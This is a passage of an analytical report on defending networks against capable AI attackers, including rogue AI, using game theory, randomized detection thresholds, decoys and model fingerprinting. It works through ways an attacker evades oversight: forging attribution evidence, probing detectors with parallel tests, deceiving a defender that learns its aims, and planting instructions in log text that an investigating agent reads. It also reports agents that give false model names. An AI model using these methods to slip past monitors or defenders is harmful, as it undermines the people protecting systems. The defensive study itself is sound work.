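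Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in detection always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or missing an attack that the defender would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. Other improvements can weaken it. The next two examples use invented numbers and keep the 75% requirement.

- Detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify. Suppose 50 attacks a year carry traces that point to A, and A is behind 45 of them. The defender is 90% sure and retaliates each time. Better sensors then reveal 50 more attacks with the same traces, of which A is behind only 25. Now A is behind 70 of 100, the defender is only 70% sure, and it stops retaliating altogether.
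- Pursuing too much certainty. Suppose 100 attacks point to A, which is behind 80 of them, so the defender always retaliates. New forensic tools sort them into 50 clear cases, 48 of them A's, and 50 doubtful cases, 32 of them A's. The defender now retaliates only in the clear cases. It hits the wrong party 2 times instead of 20, but A gets away with 32 attacks.

In both examples the defender decides after it has seen the evidence. A defender that commits to a rule beforehand could keep retaliating in doubtful cases. Baliga and colleagues find that commitment improves deterrence, though under the best rule the defender doesn't always retaliate more after every signal. A pre-delegated response is a commitment of this kind, but it also commits the defender to hitting the innocent parties in those doubtful cases.

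In the basic model, the signal's errors are random. A forger does better than chance because it chooses who is identified as the attacker, so it escapes blame and also makes the defender damage an enemy or a bystander. A rogue AI would make attackers harder to identify even if it never forged anything. If it attacked constantly and had little to lose from retaliation, it would be the likely suspect in every case, so states could attack more freely.

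*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND, a US research organization, ran an exercise on a version of this problem four times. In the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so their main need was to attribute the attack quickly. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate. Some feared that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely.

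The four role-played meetings show how much an attacker could gain by forging evidence of who was responsible, though not how often attribution would fail. If the right response to China would be a serious mistake against a rogue AI, an AI that plants Chinese traces can lead the United States to make that mistake. The participants also asked for a detailed response plan before any crisis. Such a plan saves time, but if it assigns a different response to each culprit, an attacker who can forge the attribution can choose which response it triggers.

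### Requiring several sources to agree

One way to make a defense harder to set off on purpose is to have it act only when several independent sources agree. Suppose a company monitors three channels, which are network traffic, the software on each laptop and the login records. An attacker can forge each channel with probability 0.2, and each channel detects a real attack with probability 0.9. A defense that relies on one channel responds to 20% of attempted forgeries and 90% of real attacks.

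If the defense responds when at least two of the three channels agree, a forgery succeeds with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, and the defense catches 97.2% of real attacks. Both figures are better than with one channel. If all three must agree, a forgery succeeds only 0.8% of the time, but the defense catches just 72.9% of real attacks. It is also easier to evade on purpose, because an attacker has to silence only one channel instead of two.

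A forger who makes ten independent attempts does better, with about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once under the two-of-three rule and about an 8% chance under the three-of-three rule.

The figures also assume that each channel is hard to forge. The two-of-three rule resists forgery better than a single channel only if the attacker can forge each channel less than half the time. If a more capable attacker can forge each one half the time, the rule responds to 50% of forgeries, the same as a single channel. If the attacker can forge each one 80% of the time, the rule responds to 89.6%, compared with 80% for a single channel.

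The assumption that matters most is independence. Suppose that in some share of cases one weakness governs all three channels, so that they are all right or all wrong together, while each channel taken alone is as reliable as before:

| Share of cases with a common weakness | Forgeries that succeed, two of three | Forgeries that succeed, three of three | Real attacks caught, two of three | Real attacks caught, three of three |
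|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 0.8% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| Half | 15.2% | 10.4% | 93.6% | 81.5% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |

If the channels share a weakness in half the cases, the strict rule lets through 13 times as many forgeries as before. The three channels protect the company no better than one would if they share a weakness in every case.

Separate checks can easily share a weakness. Three sensors may send their data through one server, or one language model may read all three reports. The repair agents in Pasquini and colleagues' tests could consult error counts, logs and traces (records of a request's path through the system), and the attacker's requests could affect all of these. A spike in the error count seemed to support the explanation in the log, but the attacker had caused both. The two decision programs in Zhang and colleagues' system have different goals but read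 the same measurements, so their agreement doesn't protect against a forgery good enough to convince the skeptical one.

Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one trustworthy channel always survives. Under that assumption, a forgery never triggers the three-of-three rule, but it triggers the two-of-three rule 4% of the time, when the attacker forges both of the other channels. If those two channels share a weakness, the rate can reach 20%. A defender who knows which channel is trustworthy can require its confirmation for every drastic response.

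The best candidate is a check that the defender starts, because outsiders have less control over what it contains. A technician can telephone the user of a suspicious laptop, and a repair agent can load the website's real pages before it changes anything. In Pasquini and colleagues' main tests, the services had no faults and the alert came only from the attacker's failing requests. An agent that tried the ordinary pages would probably have found them working. A stronger attacker could overload the site until those pages failed too. The check would then confirm a fault without identifying its cause, and the agent would have to go back to the logs.

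## What an attacker gains from knowing the rules

Many companies run the same few security products, often with default settings, and an attacker can buy a copy and read the manual. A highly capable AI attacker could probably also work out a company's own settings from its past responses and the habits of its staff. The easiest way to see how much this helps the attacker is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the rules as well as the company does.

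Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software scores each laptop's copying activity from 0 to 100, and that for each point an intruder reaches, it gains one unit and the company loses one. If the software disconnects any laptop that scores above 50, an intruder that knows this stays just below 50 and gains nearly 50 units.

Now suppose the software draws a new threshold for each intrusion, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. An intruder that goes above the threshold gets nothing and loses 20, for instance because it has to break in again. At activity level x the chance of this is x/100, so its average gain is

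x × (1 − x/100) − 20 × x/100 = 0.8x − x²/100

The intruder's average gain is highest at x = 40, where it gains 40 in 60% of cases and loses 20 in the rest, for an average of 16. Even an intruder that knows the distribution perfectly can't do better than this, because the threshold doesn't exist until the software draws it.

Precise knowledge also helps an intruder less when the threshold is random. Against the fixed threshold, copying at 51 instead of 49 turns a gain of 49 into a loss of 20. Against the random threshold, an intruder that knows nothing and happens to guess 30 or 50 still gains 15 on average, so knowing the distribution perfectly adds about 1 unit.

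The penalty of 20 doesn't matter under the fixed threshold, because an informed intruder never triggers the response. Against the random threshold, a rogue AI that loses nothing when a response hits it would copy at 50 and average 25. That is more than the 16 it would average with the penalty, but half of what it gets under the fixed threshold.

The random threshold causes false alarms when it is drawn low. A harmless user at level 10 never reaches a fixed threshold of 50 but sets off the random one a tenth of the time. If the company has 1,000 such cases a year and loses 0.5 units on each false alarm, it loses 50 units a year. The random threshold cuts the average loss per intrusion from nearly 50 units to 24, so two intrusions a year are enough to offset the false alarms.

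The company can do better by drawing from a narrower range:

| Rule | Intruder's best level | Intruder's average gain | Company's average loss | False alarms at level 10 | False alarms at level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50 | just below 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed at 25 | just below 25 | about 25 | about 25 | 0% | 100% |
| Random, 0 to 100 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 10% | 30% |
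| Random, 20 to 80 | 30 | 21.7 | 25 | 0% | 17% |

If the company draws the threshold from 20 to 80 instead of 0 to 100, it loses only one more unit per intrusion, and the user at level 10 is never cut off. But if all harmless users stay around level 10, a fixed threshold of 25 does just as well, so the company doesn't need to randomize. Randomizing helps when some harmless users are about as active as an intruder would like to be, because a low fixed threshold would cut them off every time.

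### Committing first

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will observe it and choose the best reply. The strategy can be to pick an action at random, in which case the follower knows the probability of each action but not which one the leader picked.

It seems as if the leader should suffer from showing its hand, but it often gains. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

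| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives it a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing a and b half the time each, the follower gets 0.5 from either reply. If the leader leans very slightly toward b, the follower prefers d, and the leader averages just under 2.5.

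The leader gains by promising to play b half the time, although b is always the worse move for the leader once the follower has chosen. A person deciding in the moment would be tempted to play a. Pre-delegated responses are useful partly because software will carry out a costly response, such as disconnecting a server that earns money, when a manager might hesitate.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove the general result for two players. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator gives each side private advice that it wants to follow. For Nash equilibria, the main step is that the leader can commit to the strategy it would have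 played in the equilibrium. The follower's best reply then leaves the leader no worse off if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, which the leader can usually ensure by adjusting its strategy slightly, as in the example.

The best rule a company can commit to is at least as good as switching the response off, even against an attacker that knows the rule perfectly, because "never respond" is one of the available rules. Cavusoglu and colleagues found the same for a detector that the firm configures optimally. However, the company has to find the best rule, and the proof depends on assumptions that a highly capable AI attacker may not satisfy.

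### If the attacker might not be watching

A company often can't tell whether an attacker has studied its rules. Korzhyk and colleagues worked on this problem for physical security, where police at Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals were already using Stackelberg games to randomize their schedules. In a security game, the defender spreads limited guards over several targets and the attacker picks one to strike. If the attacker strikes a target, having guarded it always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

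They found that the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if two conditions hold:

- The attacker strikes only one target.
- Any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group.

The defender can then play the same strategy whether or not anybody is watching. Airport checkpoints meet the condition about guards because each covers one place, but air marshals don't because they have to fly whole round trips. Breaking the condition seems to matter little in practice. In randomly generated games with ten targets and a single attack, the best commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of cases, even when the guards' schedules broke the condition.

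The condition about single attacks matters far more, and an AI that can run many copies of itself is likely to break it. When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, the two strategies often differed. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker strikes two of them. The defender loses 11 if the first target is struck, or 10 if it is guarded, so the guard hardly helps there. If either of the others is struck, the defender loses 3 without the guard and nothing with it.

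If the attacker can't see the strategy, the guard should ignore the first target and split its time between the others. The attacker then always strikes the first target, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the attacker can see the strategy, the guard should spend two thirds of its time at the first target. That is just enough to make the attacker strike the other two instead, and the defender loses only 5.

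So the defender is 7.5 units better off because the attacker knows the rule. If the defender commits to this strategy and the attacker turns out not to be watching, the defender loses about 12.8 instead of 12.5. At these payoffs, a company unsure whether it is being watched should commit anyway and make its rule as visible as it can.

Attackers may see only part of what a defender does. For example, an outsider can see that a website locks accounts but not whether anyone investigates afterwards. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) models this by grouping defender actions that look the same from outside. The attacker learns how often the defender uses each group. Within a group, the defender can only build a reputation for doing what suits it best, because nobody would notice if it switched to another action in the group.

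In one of Conitzer's games, the defender gets a payoff of 2 if it can't commit and 6.5 if it can commit and the attacker can tell all four of its actions apart. If the attacker can tell only which of two pairs an action belongs to, the defender gets 3.5. Conitzer also constructs extreme games in which hiding the difference between two actions destroys nearly all the value of commitment. In simulations of games with random payoffs, the defender got most of that value once the attacker could distinguish two groups of actions. Those simulations also assumed a trusted mediator, so they are weak evidence about company networks.

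In Conitzer's model, the defender is never worse off when the attacker can distinguish more of its actions. Commitment therefore works well against a very observant AI, provided that the AI sees only the probabilities the defender commits to.

### Seeing the draw

The random threshold loses its advantage if the intruder can see which threshold was drawn. The intruder then copies just below it every time and gains nearly 50 on average, the same as with a fixed threshold of 50. The models rule this out by assumption. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), for instance, the attacker observes the defender's probabilities through surveillance but never sees where the guards are on the day.

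Even a partial leak helps the intruder substantially. Suppose the intruder learns only whether the threshold is above or below 50. If it is above, the intruder copies at 50 and gains 50 for certain. If it is below, the intruder does best by copying at 15, which gains 4.5 on average. The average gain across both cases is about 27, up from 16 without the leak.

Software often computes its random numbers from a starting value, and an intruder that controls the laptop might realistically read that value or the threshold itself. The company can draw the threshold on a separate machine after the activity report arrives, which leaves nothing on the laptop to read. This works until the intruder gets into the separate machine too. The software must also draw a new threshold for each intrusion, because an intruder can find a fixed one by testing it.

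### More than one attacker

Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions do not hold in games with three or more players. Once the leader has committed, the remaining players play a game among themselves, which may have several stable outcomes, some of them bad for the leader. So committing to an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the leader the equilibrium payoff.

A real company faces several attackers at once, including criminals, possibly a hostile state, and perhaps one day a rogue AI. If several misaligned systems cooperated, as Finnveden expects, they might behave enough like a single player for the two-player result to apply.

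Attackers who never interact are less of a problem for the theory, but the company has to find one rule that does well on average against all of them, which is hard to compute. Korzhyk and colleagues note that exact methods for a defender facing several possible kinds of attacker work only for small security games. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

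### Learning what the attacker wants

An attacker has less to find out than a defender does, because the attacker needs to know only the rule, while the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to predict its response. In the threshold example, misjudging those payoffs adds little to the defender's loss. A company that thinks the intruder fears a penalty of 20, when it actually fears none, loses 25 per intrusion instead of 24. The added loss can be larger when the company has to decide which of its systems to protect.

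Letchford and colleagues (2009) and Blum and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that learn the attacker's payoffs. The defender commits to a series of strategies and infers the payoffs from the target the attacker chooses each time. This relies on the attacker always choosing the target that is best for it at the time. A human burglar might do that, but an AI that understands the algorithm has a reason to choose differently and mislead the defender about its payoffs.

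Gan and colleagues give an example in which one guard protects two targets, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes the unguarded one. Success is worth 3 to the attacker at target A and 1 at target B. If the defender knows these values, it guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker can then expect 0.75 from either target. It strikes A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

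Now suppose the defender doesn't know the payoffs and tests the attacker to learn them. With the guard at A 60% of the time, an honest attacker would expect 1.2 from A and 0.6 from B, so it would strike A. A deceptive attacker strikes B, as if both targets were worth 1 to it, and does the same whenever the guard spends more than half its time at A. The defender concludes that the attacker values the targets equally and guards each target half the time. The attacker then strikes A, which is consistent with its pretense, and expects 1.5. This doubles both its expected gain and the defender's expected loss, which rises to 0.5.

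The defender cannot distinguish this attacker from one that truly values both targets equally. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games it is always optimal for the attacker to mislead the defender into playing its own maximin strategy, the one that does best against the worst possible attacker. The defender can calculate that strategy with no information about the attacker, so it gains nothing from trying to learn the attacker's preferences.

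As long as the attacker keeps up its pretense, the defender gets at least its maximin payoff, so deception can take away the benefit of learning but can't make the defender worse off than if it had assumed the worst. Gan and colleagues leave out attackers that drop the pretense because they reason that the defender would notice, but a rogue AI that needed to succeed only once might not care about being noticed.

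Later work finds the same weakness in a wider range of games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can always calculate optimal or near-optimal false payoffs for deceiving the leader, under various assumptions about how the leader learns. But *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) reports that the result that the leader gets only its maximin payoff doesn't carry over to Stackelberg games in general.

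The proposed remedy is for the defender to commit to a policy that lists what it will play after each thing it might learn, instead of always playing what it has learned to be best. The attacker can know this policy. In the example, a defender that learns "both targets are worth the same" could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker that claims to value them equally must then strike B to stay consistent, and it gains about 0.5, compared with 0.75 if it had been honest.

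That change deters only one lie. If the attacker claims that A is worth 1.1, a defender who plays what it has learned guards A about 52% of the time, and the attacker still gains about 1.43 from attacking A. The policy therefore has to cover every claim the attacker could make. Gan and colleagues found a fast algorithm that computes such a policy for security games when the defender can list all the possible types of attacker, and under that policy honesty is the attacker's best choice. Without such a list, they suggest a rougher method that partly randomizes how ties between targets are broken, so that a liar can't count on the outcome it wants.

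They tested both on random games and measured how much of the defender's payoff against an honest attacker remained when the attacker was deceptive. When the possible attackers had random payoffs, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little. The loss became large once the possible attackers included one whose gains are exactly the defender's losses, because every other type then wanted to pose as that one. The best policy still recovered most of the loss and sometimes nearly all of it. A company worried about rogue AI can't rule out that type, so it should expect the harder case.

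The remedy's weak point is its list of the attacker's possible aims, since few people would claim to know all the aims a misaligned AI might have. Outside security games, it is also NP-hard in general to find even an approximately optimal countermeasure. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes another approach, in which a leader that is more patient than the follower can get truthful responses from it. That may work against criminals who need money this month, but an AI that could wait for years would probably be more patient than any company.

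These results also qualify the good performance of the rules Hammar and Stadler trained. Their attacker adapted, but they set its payoffs themselves, so the defender didn't have to infer them from the attacker's behavior.

### Moves that nobody listed

All the guarantees above assume that the defender has a complete list of what the attacker can do. In a security game, this is the list of targets, and in the threshold example, it is the activity levels from 0 to 100. A highly capable AI is the attacker most likely to have a move that isn't on the list.

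Suppose the intruder knows a hidden way to copy data that the software doesn't measure, but it is so slow that it gains only 45. Against the fixed threshold of 50, the intruder uses ordinary copying, which gains more. When the company switches to the random threshold, ordinary copying gains only 16, so the intruder uses the hidden way. The company's loss per intrusion falls from about 50 to 45 instead of to 24. The company still loses 50 units a year to false alarms, so it needs ten intrusions a year to break even instead of two. If the hidden way gains 60, the intruder uses it under either rule, and the random threshold only adds false alarms.

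The randomized rule can then be worse than the simple one it replaced. This would be hard to notice, because the software would show fewer intruders near the threshold, as if the rule were working.

Security games also leave out forged triggers, because they assume that guarding a target always hurts the attacker, whereas a forger benefits when the defense acts. A random threshold makes forging easier if its range includes low values. To push a harmless user from level 10 over a fixed threshold of 50, an attacker has to add more than 40 points of activity. If the threshold is drawn from 0 to 100, adding 10 points sets off the response a fifth of the time. Drawing from 20 to 80 avoids this, since a user at level 20 never sets off the response. Preventing forgery is a better reason for the narrower range than reducing false alarms.

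Defenders know about forging, so they can add it to the attacker's options and recalculate the best rule. Against a single attacker with known payoffs, this restores the guarantee. They can't do this for a flaw that nobody has found. Claude Mythos's discoveries suggest that many such flaws remain, though defenders can use similar systems to find them first.

An attacker that knows the defender's rules can also choose in advance a move that no rule covers. It has a reason to save that move, because the defender will add a rule for it after the attacker has used it and the defender has understood what happened. A patient attacker would therefore keep the move for a target where a single success is enough.

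## Finding the rules by many parallel probes

An attacker that can't read a rule in a manual can find it by testing. Suppose the software that disconnects laptops for copying too much has a fixed but secret threshold. An intruder that controls several laptops copies files at level 50 on one of them. If nothing happens, the threshold is higher, and the intruder tries 75. If the software disconnects the laptop, the intruder tries 25 on another. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests are enough to find the threshold to within one unit, because 2⁷ is 128.

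Every test above the threshold costs the intruder a laptop and gives the company an alarm. An intruder that wants to limit its losses has to search more slowly:

| Laptops the intruder is willing to lose | Tests needed at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 |

An attacker that can lose only one laptop has to climb one level at a time until the software reacts. If it can lose two, it can start with large steps and switch to small ones after losing the first, which cuts the number of tests from 99 to 14.

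The search fails if the software draws a new threshold for every test. A laptop that survives at level 40 shows only that the threshold for that test was above 40. By repeating the test, the intruder can estimate how often the threshold falls below 40, to within about 10 percentage points after 100 tests and 1 point after 10,000. It can't learn more than the distribution, and in the earlier randomized-threshold example, knowing the distribution perfectly was worth only about one unit per intrusion. If the software instead draws the threshold once a day, an intruder that finds it with seven tests in the morning can use it for the rest of the day.

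### Rules with many inputs

Most detectors weigh many measurements. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied detectors that multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and block whatever scores above a limit, as many spam filters did. In outline, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then changes the first into the second step by step until the filter lets it through. From there, the attacker changes one measurement at a time and sees how far it can go before the filter blocks the message again, which gives that measurement's relative weight.

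With 50 measurements and seven tests for each search, this takes about 51 × 7 = 357 tests. The attacker then knows which measurement lowers the score most per unit of effort and changes only that one. Lowd and Meek proved that, when the measurements vary continuously, an attacker can get as close as it likes to the least effort needed to pass. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of measurements.

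Nelson and colleagues (2012) showed that the attacker doesn't need to work out the weights. Suppose the detector blocks a convex region (one with no dents or holes) around the attacker's preferred attack, and the effort of disguising the attack is the total size of the changes to its measurements. The attacker picks an amount of effort and creates variants that each use all of it to move a single measurement up or down, which gives 100 variants for 50 measurements.

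If one variant passes, the attacker has a working attack at that effort. If the detector blocks all 100, it also blocks every mixture of them, so nothing at that effort or below can pass, and the attacker has to try more effort. Seven rounds take at most 700 tests, and Nelson and colleagues found ways to use fewer.

Many of those tests fail, and each failure is a blocked attack that the company can log. The guarantee also doesn't cover detectors built on neural networks, because their blocked region can have any shape. There are few public measurements of how many tests it takes to map such a detector. But a real attacker can do without the guarantee, because it only needs a variant that passes, not the best one.

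Attackers' AI agents already seem to learn from blocked attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* relays Microsoft's account of a break-in at an internet provider. The attackers changed accounts, tools and routes after each failure, and they diagnosed and got around blocked connections within minutes. Microsoft thinks this speed strongly suggests that AI directed the work, though it can't establish that the operation ran without people.

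Error messages make it easier for an attacker to learn the rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies not to show outsiders error messages that an agent could use to plan its next move, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Hiding these messages also gives honest customers less help when something goes wrong.

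### What running in parallel adds

An attacker made of many copies can test many levels at once, which saves time but sets off more alarms. If 99 copies each test a different possible level for the fixed threshold, they find it in one round but set off about 50 alarms on average. Two rounds of nine tests also find it, with nine alarms on average. A single copy that halves the range with each test needs seven rounds and sets off three or four alarms. In Nelson and colleagues' method, all 100 variants in a round can run at once, so 700 tests take as long as seven run one after another.

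The attacker gains more by spreading its probes over many victims. Suppose a defender notices each probe with probability 1%. The chance that 500 probes all pass unnoticed is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%, and on average defenders notice five. If the attacker sends all 500 to one company, that company almost certainly gets an alarm and probably gets several. If it sends one probe to each of 500 companies that share no information, about five of them get a single alarm. An attacker that can run 700 agents, as in July's intrusion at Hugging Face, has enough to do this.

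How much an alarm means depends on how many false ones the company already gets. Suppose the average is one a week. If an attacker's probes add five in one week, the company has six, and chance alone would produce six or more about once in 32 years. If they add only one, the company has two, and chance alone produces at least two about once a month. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on how fragmented the defenders' information is.

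How much an attacker learns from parallel probes depends on whether the companies run the same rule. One probe at each of 500 companies helps the attacker learn the default settings of a product they all use, but not a limit that one company chose for itself.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, doubts that being unusual still protects anyone. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports his argument that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while agents are cheap enough to comb through any company's own applications and forgotten websites. He is probably right that agents can find weaknesses this way. But an agent can learn a company's own limit only by testing it at that company, where all the alarms arrive in one place.

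An attacker that buys a copy of the product can do much of its testing in private, without alerting the target company. Ten thousand tests then take only computing time. But the attacker can't learn the company's own settings or random draws from the copy. Some products also send each case to the vendor's servers for a verdict, so the vendor can notice a customer who submits thousands of slightly different attacks.

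### What defenders can do about probing

If the 500 companies pool their alarms, they gain little by counting them. They would expect 500 false alarms a week, give or take 22, so five more from the attacker's probes would go unnoticed. The reports need a detail that links the probes. Suppose the five probes share a detail that only one false alarm in 1,000 has by chance. False alarms would then produce an average of half a match a week, and five or more matches in the same week only about once in 110 years.

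Defenders struggle to find identifying details that an attacker can't easily change. Internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files are the easiest details for defenders to share, but attackers can easily replace both. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security vendor, argues that such details may now expire before defenders can publish and act on them.

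There is some evidence for this. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a spring 2026 intrusion, investigated by Google, in which AI agents switched addresses without human help. The attacker worked from a victim's cloud account, so its traffic came from legitimate addresses. If a pool of companies had blocked those addresses automatically, every member would have cut off the victim. A pooled blocklist thus lets a forger make hundreds of companies respond at once.

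Companies can also delay a probe's result. Online games often ban cheaters in waves, long after detecting them, so that the makers of a cheat can't tell which change gave it away. If the laptop software waited a day before disconnecting anything, a search by halves would take a week. An attacker with more laptops could still finish in two days with 18 tests, or in one day with 99. So the delay mainly forces the attacker to choose between probing slowly and running more tests, which are easier to notice.

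Delay also gives a real intruder more time. At the internet provider, the attackers were reading customer records seven minutes after Microsoft's first sign of activity. An invisible response avoids this problem. The software could, for instance, keep answering the intruder from a copy of the system filled with fake data. But somebody has to build a believable copy, and an employee the software wrongly suspects might spend a day working on fake files.

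Changing a rule makes what the attacker has learned about it useless, but only if the company changes it faster than the attacker can search. A weekly change won't stop a search that takes ten minutes. If the rule is a whole detector rather than a number, the company also has to check every new version for false alarms, and its help desk can't tell a locked-out employee what to avoid next time.

The last reply is to make each new identity cost money. If opening an account costs $2, for instance because it needs a working phone number, 500 probes from 500 accounts cost $1,000. That might stop a petty criminal, but it is little compared with the budget of up to $1 million in IAPS's minimum for a highly capable attacker. The extra step can also drive away real customers. If a shop with 50,000 new customers a year loses one in 100 of them this way, it loses 500 a year.

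The NCSC recommends a milder version, which includes slowing down account creation and limiting how many requests each account or session can make. Attackers already get around such limits by password spraying, trying a few common passwords on each of many accounts so that no account gets enough wrong attempts to be locked. Password spraying occurred in 18.4% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts, according to Microsoft figures in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

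An attacker can also steal accounts that someone else has paid for. Google's researchers found a server with more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys, along with software that checked them in real time. Charging for new accounts does little to stop such an attacker, so the company has to rely on noticing when an existing account behaves differently.

### The bursts that AI agents leave

The agents in recent attacks have mostly been noisy. Many attackers use programs such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which run a team of AI agents against a target. Developers first built these programs to test a company's security with its permission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and attributes their low cost partly to cheap open models.

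The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to many such incidents by November, and it tells organizations to look for sudden bursts of activity. Ireland's cyber security agency says these programs currently tend to act quickly rather than stealthily. Microsoft found that the program's quick changes of method and duplicated work left many traces at the internet provider. Microsoft saw similar patterns in seven other intrusions, though it hasn't confirmed that the same program was behind them.

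This helps defenders now, but it is weak evidence about a highly capable AI attacker. These are intrusions that somebody detected, and a quiet agent is less likely to be detected. The NCSC also says the attackers went after easy targets, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, where stealth brings little benefit.

Stronger models can break into harder targets. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results don't show whether a model could evade a capable security team, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions against treating them as evidence that it could.

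### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server, file or password that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Any contact with it is suspicious, so probing it is enough to trigger the defense.

If a company hides 10 decoys among 1,000 shared folders, an intruder that opens 10 folders at random has about a 90% chance of missing every decoy. The chance falls to 35% if it opens 100 folders, and to about 0.1% if it opens 500. Dividing the folders among many copies of the intruder doesn't help, because only the total number opened matters. Decoys rarely cause false alarms, so a company can take a single alarm seriously without seeing anyone else's reports.

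In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) connected a decoy to an AI agent that investigates whoever touches it. The decoy was a storage folder on Amazon's cloud, named like a company's finance archive and filled with fake password and backup files. The system groups the resulting events into sessions by source address, access key, account and folder, and ends a session after 15 minutes without activity. The agent then looks up the account's history and permissions and writes a report for a human analyst.

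They tested it with ten scripted attacks, such as listing the files, downloading several of them, or downloading a file and deleting it. The agent reconstructed nine completely, and they found no claims in its reports that they couldn't trace to the evidence. They scored the reports themselves, didn't compare the agent with any other method, and used no AI attackers. They also don't name the language models behind the agent.

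The stated total time from the first event to the report is four to five minutes, including three minutes of waiting for the session to end. This conflicts with a session that ends only after 15 quiet minutes, so the real speed is unclear.

In the tenth attack, the most relevant to probing, the script listed the files, paused for 20 minutes and then downloaded some. The agent treated the two halves as unrelated incidents because the pause was longer than 15 minutes. An attacker who used a different key for each step would get the same result without pausing, since the key is one of the four grouping fields. Probes can therefore look unrelated even inside one company. Manivannan and Alharthi describe a fix that would rejoin sessions over a longer period, but they haven't built it. It only works if the sessions share at least the account or the key, so an attacker with enough stolen accounts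 would avoid it.

The design's main attraction is that it gives the agent fewer cases to investigate. In the paper's example, a cloud account logs a million events a day, so an ordinary detector that flags one in 10,000 gives the agent 100 cases a day. A decoy produces a case only when somebody touches it.

As with other logs, the attacker writes part of a decoy's log. It chooses the names of the files it asks for and how its software describes itself. Manivannan and Alharthi group sessions only by fields that Amazon fills in, so an attacker can't change the grouping by writing odd text. But the agent still reads that text, and they acknowledge that their prototype does nothing to stop the agent from following instructions hidden in it. If the decoy also accepts uploads, an attacker can leave whole files for the agent to find.

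An intruder can also touch a decoy on purpose. Suppose an intruder has stolen the key that the payroll system uses, and the company automatically revokes any key that touches a decoy. If the intruder opens a decoy with that key, the company revokes it and shuts down its own payroll. Manivannan and Alharthi mention automatic revocation as a possible extension but did not test it.

### Fingerprinting the attacking model

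Decoys can also help identify the attacker. This might supply the detail that pooled reports need, because an attacker can change its address more easily than the model it runs on. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoys to find out which model drives an attacking agent and which harness it uses, meaning the software around the model that gives it tools and runs its commands. (Pasquini also led the tests with forged log entries.)

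One trap is a fake server that holds what look like access keys for electrical substations. Callers must name the model they run on before the server opens a session, and they must write several notes for a change log before it releases the keys. Both requirements resemble ordinary office procedure, and the notes give a classifier enough free text to compare with samples from known models.

The tests covered 15 models in three popular harnesses, plus Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 only, on seven kinds of attack. The strongest closed models mostly refuse such work, so few were included. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model, and one agent running on Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts under 69 different names. The trap rejects common false names, so an agent that keeps trying tends to give its real name eventually.

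Taking the first plausible name as the true one identified the right model in 89% of runs. Writing style alone was right 45% and 54% of the time on the two traps that collected text, compared with 7% for random guessing among 15 models. Using the name when there was one and the style otherwise was right 90% to 92% of the time, even for harnesses and kinds of attack that the classifier had no samples of.

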